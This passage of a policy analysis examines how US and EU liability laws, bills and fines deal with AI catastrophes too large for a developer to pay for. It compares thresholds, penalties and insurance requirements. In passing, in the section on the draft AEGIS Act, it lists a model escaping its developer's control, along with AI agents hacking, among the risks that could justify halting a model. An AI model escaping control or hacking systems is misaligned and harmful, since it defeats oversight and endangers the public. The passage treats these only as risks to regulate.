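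Weil also criticizes rules for enforcing familiar precautions without encouraging anyone to invent better ones. Liability does encourage invention, but only up to what the developer can pay. A discovery that halved the chance of an accident at every level of spending would be worth about $5.9 billion a year to a developer that could pay for the full $5 trillion accident, but only $1.2 billion to one with $200 billion. If a standard already required care of 6.4, the discovery would save the poorer developer only about $0.3 billion a year in expected damages.

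Competitors could also copy the discovery without paying for the research. Weil therefore supports prizes and other public subsidies for safety research. Neither liability nor a safety standard removes the need for these subsidies.

#### Reach beyond one country

Strict rules or strict liability could drive developers abroad, where American victims might be unable to collect judgments against them. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, especially the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, but he doubts it is feasible.

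Regulation can reach somewhat further, because a country can refuse to let a foreign company sell its model there until the company meets local safety rules. The United States already turns away oil tankers whose owners can't prove they could pay for a spill. A sales ban doesn't work for an open-weight model that people can download from abroad, or for a system that causes a worldwide disaster before its developer tries to sell it. In those cases, preventing the accident requires the government where the developer works to cooperate.

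Regulation may do little better than liability if governments take over the leading developers, because a government may exempt its own projects from safety rules.

Weil accepts that a private developer may be unable to stop a foreign government from stealing its model, even if the developer would be liable for any harm that followed. He therefore thinks the most advanced models may need security rules and direct government help with cyber defence.

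## What do current AI laws and bills do about harms too large to pay for?

Several American laws and bills define an AI catastrophe as an accident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. This definition covers accidents just over $1 billion, which a company with $200 billion could easily pay for, as well as a $5 trillion accident that would bankrupt any developer. Lawmakers have mostly required plans, reports and audits for both, and have rarely asked whether the developer could pay.

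### Existing American law

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks would rather rely on existing liability laws, which they expect to work better than new rules. On 9 October the administration's new AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". The task force named no specific penalty, and a developer can't remedy all the harm if it doesn't have the money.

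Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey conclude in RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024) that developers could face considerable liability under existing law after a large disaster, especially those that neglect the industry's leading safety practices. They are much less sure how courts would rule when someone else misuses a model. If criminals used one to attack a power grid, the developer would argue that the criminals caused the harm, and courts in different states might disagree about whether the developer should have guarded against them.

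Victims can also sue under product liability, which is strict in principle. But in many states, a claimant who alleges a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. That requirement is hard to meet when nobody knows how to make the model safe, and it brings back much of the inquiry into the developer's care that strict liability was supposed to avoid.

Courts have only begun to decide whether these rules cover AI. In Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, the company argued that its chatbot was a service, not a product. According to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, the judge let the product claims proceed because they concerned alleged design defects, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed. This reasoning might easily extend to an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers. It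 fits less well when a model explains how to make a biological weapon, because the harm comes from the information itself.

*How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (Stone, 2026) describes a lawsuit over sexually explicit images that xAI's chatbot allegedly made from photographs of the claimant. She sued only the developer, not the users who requested the images, and her claims include strict product liability, negligence and public nuisance.

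AI developers have fewer legal shields than social media companies. Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) write in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* that most people accept that it doesn't cover text a company's own AI model helped to produce. California has also passed AB 316, which stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system acted autonomously.

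These changes make it easier to win a lawsuit, but they don't add to what the winner can collect.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems. Member states must write it into their national law, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Even a careful manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product. The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is probably right.

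The EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect, as long as the cap was at least €70 million. Its replacement doesn't include that option. This greatly increases liability for a developer that can pay, but a developer that caused a $5 trillion accident would still go bankrupt before paying the full amount.

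The directive also leaves out much of the harm that an AI catastrophe could cause. It covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses or damage to property used only for business. A cyberattack that halted thousands of companies without hurting anyone might therefore produce few claims. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could exempt some open-weight models.

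Like other manufacturers, developers may also be able to escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the member state has removed this defence. Frontier AI developers could raise it more often than makers of most products, because researchers often discover what a model can do only after its release.

If the liable company has gone bankrupt or no longer exists, the directive allows a member state to compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably without using public money. But it doesn't require member states to create such a scheme or manufacturers to buy insurance.

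In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims easier to prove. Under the proposal, officials would later have considered whether some AI operators should face strict liability and have to carry insurance. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for the operators of high-risk AI systems, with liability limited to €2 million for deaths and injuries from a single operation of a system. The limit was low enough to guarantee payment, since insurers could easily have covered it, but the official American value of a single life is several times higher.

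### Bills that would make developers easier to sue

The AI LEAD Act, which two US senators introduced in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue AI developers. Drug and Device Law (2025) lists four grounds for suing: careless design, careless failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. The blog objects that the bill's findings appear to draw on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet found anyone liable.

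Under the bill, foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before they could offer a system there. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the attorney general could ask a court to block developers that didn't. Having an agent in the country would make it easier to start a lawsuit against a foreign developer, but the developer wouldn't have to keep any money where American claimants could reach it.

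A Rhode Island bill comes closer to Gabriel Weil's proposal. It would make developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the model, such as injuries the model caused by doing something that would be wrongful if a human did it. Weil's proposed punitive damages would still need separate legislation.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill applies strict liability only when a frontier model causes catastrophic harm, and only to the few companies that train or control such models. Victims would not have to prove a defect. If "catastrophic" began at $1 billion, a developer with $200 billion would face the full cost of any accident between those amounts. Above $200 billion, the developer's incentive to prevent harm would weaken, as under any liability rule. Accidents below $1 billion would remain under ordinary law, although the developer could easily pay for them.

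Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill from March 2026 would allow joint and several liability, under which victims can collect full damages from any one of the responsible companies. That would help when a small company and a rich developer both contributed to the harm, but it would do little if even the developer could not pay for it.

Interest in liability grew after the summer's security incidents. On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

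Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would also use criminal law. A developer that failed to install reasonable safeguards would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* quotes Murphy as saying that company heads who don't develop responsibly would "face prison time". Prison can deter an executive whose company could never pay the damages. The bill would also let the federal and state attorneys general sue to block hacking by AI agents, but it doesn't cover other kinds of catastrophe.

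### Bills that would protect developers from lawsuits

Illinois SB 3444 would exempt a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or very large property losses, if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Liability is already weakest for accidents of this size because the damages can exceed what the developer can pay.

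In the running example, the firm with $200 billion spends $1 billion a year on care because it could lose everything in a lawsuit after a $5 trillion accident. If it could avoid that lawsuit by publishing a few inexpensive reports, it would spend nothing on care. The yearly chance of the accident would double to 2 per cent, and the cost to society would rise from $51 billion to about $100 billion. The exception for recklessness might preserve some of the incentive to take care, depending on how easily victims could prove recklessness.

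A shield from liability could improve safety if its conditions were demanding. The firm's care and expected damages together cost it $3 billion a year, so it would accept any condition that cost less than that. Publishing safety reports costs far less, but a law that required close to $3 billion of effective precautions in return for protection would roughly triple the firm's spending on care.

A threshold for the shield could also give a developer a financial reason not to contain an accident that had already begun, because the developer would be fully liable for an accident just below the threshold but might owe nothing for a slightly worse one.

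California considered another way to protect developers from liability. Under the first version of SB 813, as Pillsbury describes it, private organisations would have certified AI systems as safe, and certified developers would have had an affirmative defence against some claims. Such a defence defeats a claim even if the victim proves the rest of the case. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and Bullock, 2025), Weil and Mackenzie Arnold warned California's policy advisers that protecting developers from liability is a risky bet while nobody knows how large the risks are or which safeguards work.

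The version California enacted in September 2026 gives developers no such defence. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that meets the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A good audit could therefore help persuade a jury that the developer had been careful, but the jury could still find the developer negligent. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. Developers do not have to hire an auditor, and the state has until 2028 to decide how auditors will qualify.

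### Laws that apply before an accident

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus, in American states and abroad, that frontier developers should write and publish plans for managing severe risks. California's SB 53 has required such plans since January 2026, along with reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties.

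Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires large developers to undergo independent audits. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* described the bill as awaiting signature, but by September Trahan's office was listing Illinois among the states with frontier safety laws.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

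In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require risk plans, incident reports and reviews by independent organisations, and would replace the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July and hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, they will have to reintroduce it. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, are preparing their own bills on independent testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

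These laws focus on large companies. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. That spares small firms the paperwork, and few could afford to train a frontier model anyway. But a start-up that builds a risky product on someone else's model, or a laboratory that publishes open weights for free, may have the fewest assets to lose in a lawsuit and also escape the strictest safety rules.

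### When could the government stop a model?

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill, the AEGIS Act, and shown it privately to members of Congress. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and accept regular reviews by outside evaluators. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework behind it covers a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The budget test would include a company that had raised a lot of money but sold little.

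An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, but no other federal agency could suspend it. The judge could halt the model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and met the usual threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

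The word "imminent" could exclude many of the risks that liability handles badly. The uninsured firm in the running example has a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $50 billion a year, which is 50 times the bill's threshold. But a judge might not call that risk imminent, because the chance of an accident on any one day is about 1 in 36,500.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft would override some state laws.

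### How large are the fines?

The table compares the largest fines under each law or proposal with the amount of damage it treats as catastrophic. The sponsors of the House draft published it in June 2026 and later split it into several bills, including the FRONTIER Act.

| Law or proposal | Largest fine | Catastrophic damage | Fine as a share of that damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | More than $1 billion | 0.1% |
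| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | More than $1 billion | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| June House draft | $1 million per violation per day | More than $1 billion | 37% if one violation lasts a year |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | No set figure | – |

These fines have to exceed what a developer saves by breaking the rule, after allowing for the chance that it will escape a fine, but they don't have to equal the harm from an accident. The firm in the running example saves about $4 billion, net of the extra damages it would expect to pay, by spending $1 billion a year on care instead of the $6.4 billion that a sensible standard would require. A $1 million fine is 0.025 per cent of that saving.

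The state fines are better suited to the duties they enforce, which mostly concern plans and reports. Publishing a plan costs little, and a large company would probably rather publish one than be known for breaking the law. But if an honest report would delay a product worth billions, the fine alone is unlikely to make the company write it.

European fines rise with the developer's revenue. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and a year at that rate would expose it to a fine of about $2 billion. Even if the regulator catches every violation, that is only half of what the firm in the example saves each year. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes American penalties that are based on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, which could eventually make the penalties as large as the savings.

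An order to stop sales may cost a developer more than any of these fines. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. At the company's third-quarter rate, three weeks of all its sales would be worth about $3.9 billion. The suspension must have cost less than that, because it covered only some models and revenue is not profit. Still, a developer that expected such an order would have a strong reason to avoid one.

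### Which laws make developers show that they could pay?

The table includes two rules from outside frontier AI law for comparison. "Not reported" means that no such requirement appears in public accounts of the bill's main duties.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Must a company show that it could pay? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from 9 December 2026 | No |
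| EU AI Act | Partly in force | No |
| California SB 53 | In force | No |
| California SB 813 | Enacted | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed by the legislature | Not reported |
| AI LEAD Act | US Senate bill | No |
| FRONTIER Act | US House bill | Not reported |
| AEGIS Act | Private draft | Not reported |
| European Parliament proposal, 2020 | Never adopted | Yes, by insurance |
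| California rules for testing self-driving cars | In force | Yes, by insurance, bond or proof of its own funds |

Under the EU AI Act, the private bodies that certify high-risk AI systems may have to insure against their own mistakes, but the Act doesn't require developers to carry insurance.

California requires a manufacturer to show that it can pay $5 million in damages before it tests a self-driving car on public roads, but lets a company train and release a frontier model without showing that it can pay anything. The $5 million is only about a third of the official value of one life, though a single car can't kill very many people.

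The EU has a more flexible rule for medical devices, including software that counts as one. Manufacturers must have enough financial cover for their potential product liability, in proportion to the device's risk and the company's size. Lawmakers therefore don't have to choose one figure for every company. But the rule requires less cover from smaller companies, which are the least able to pay for harms themselves. The developer of a general-purpose model inside the device also has no equivalent duty.
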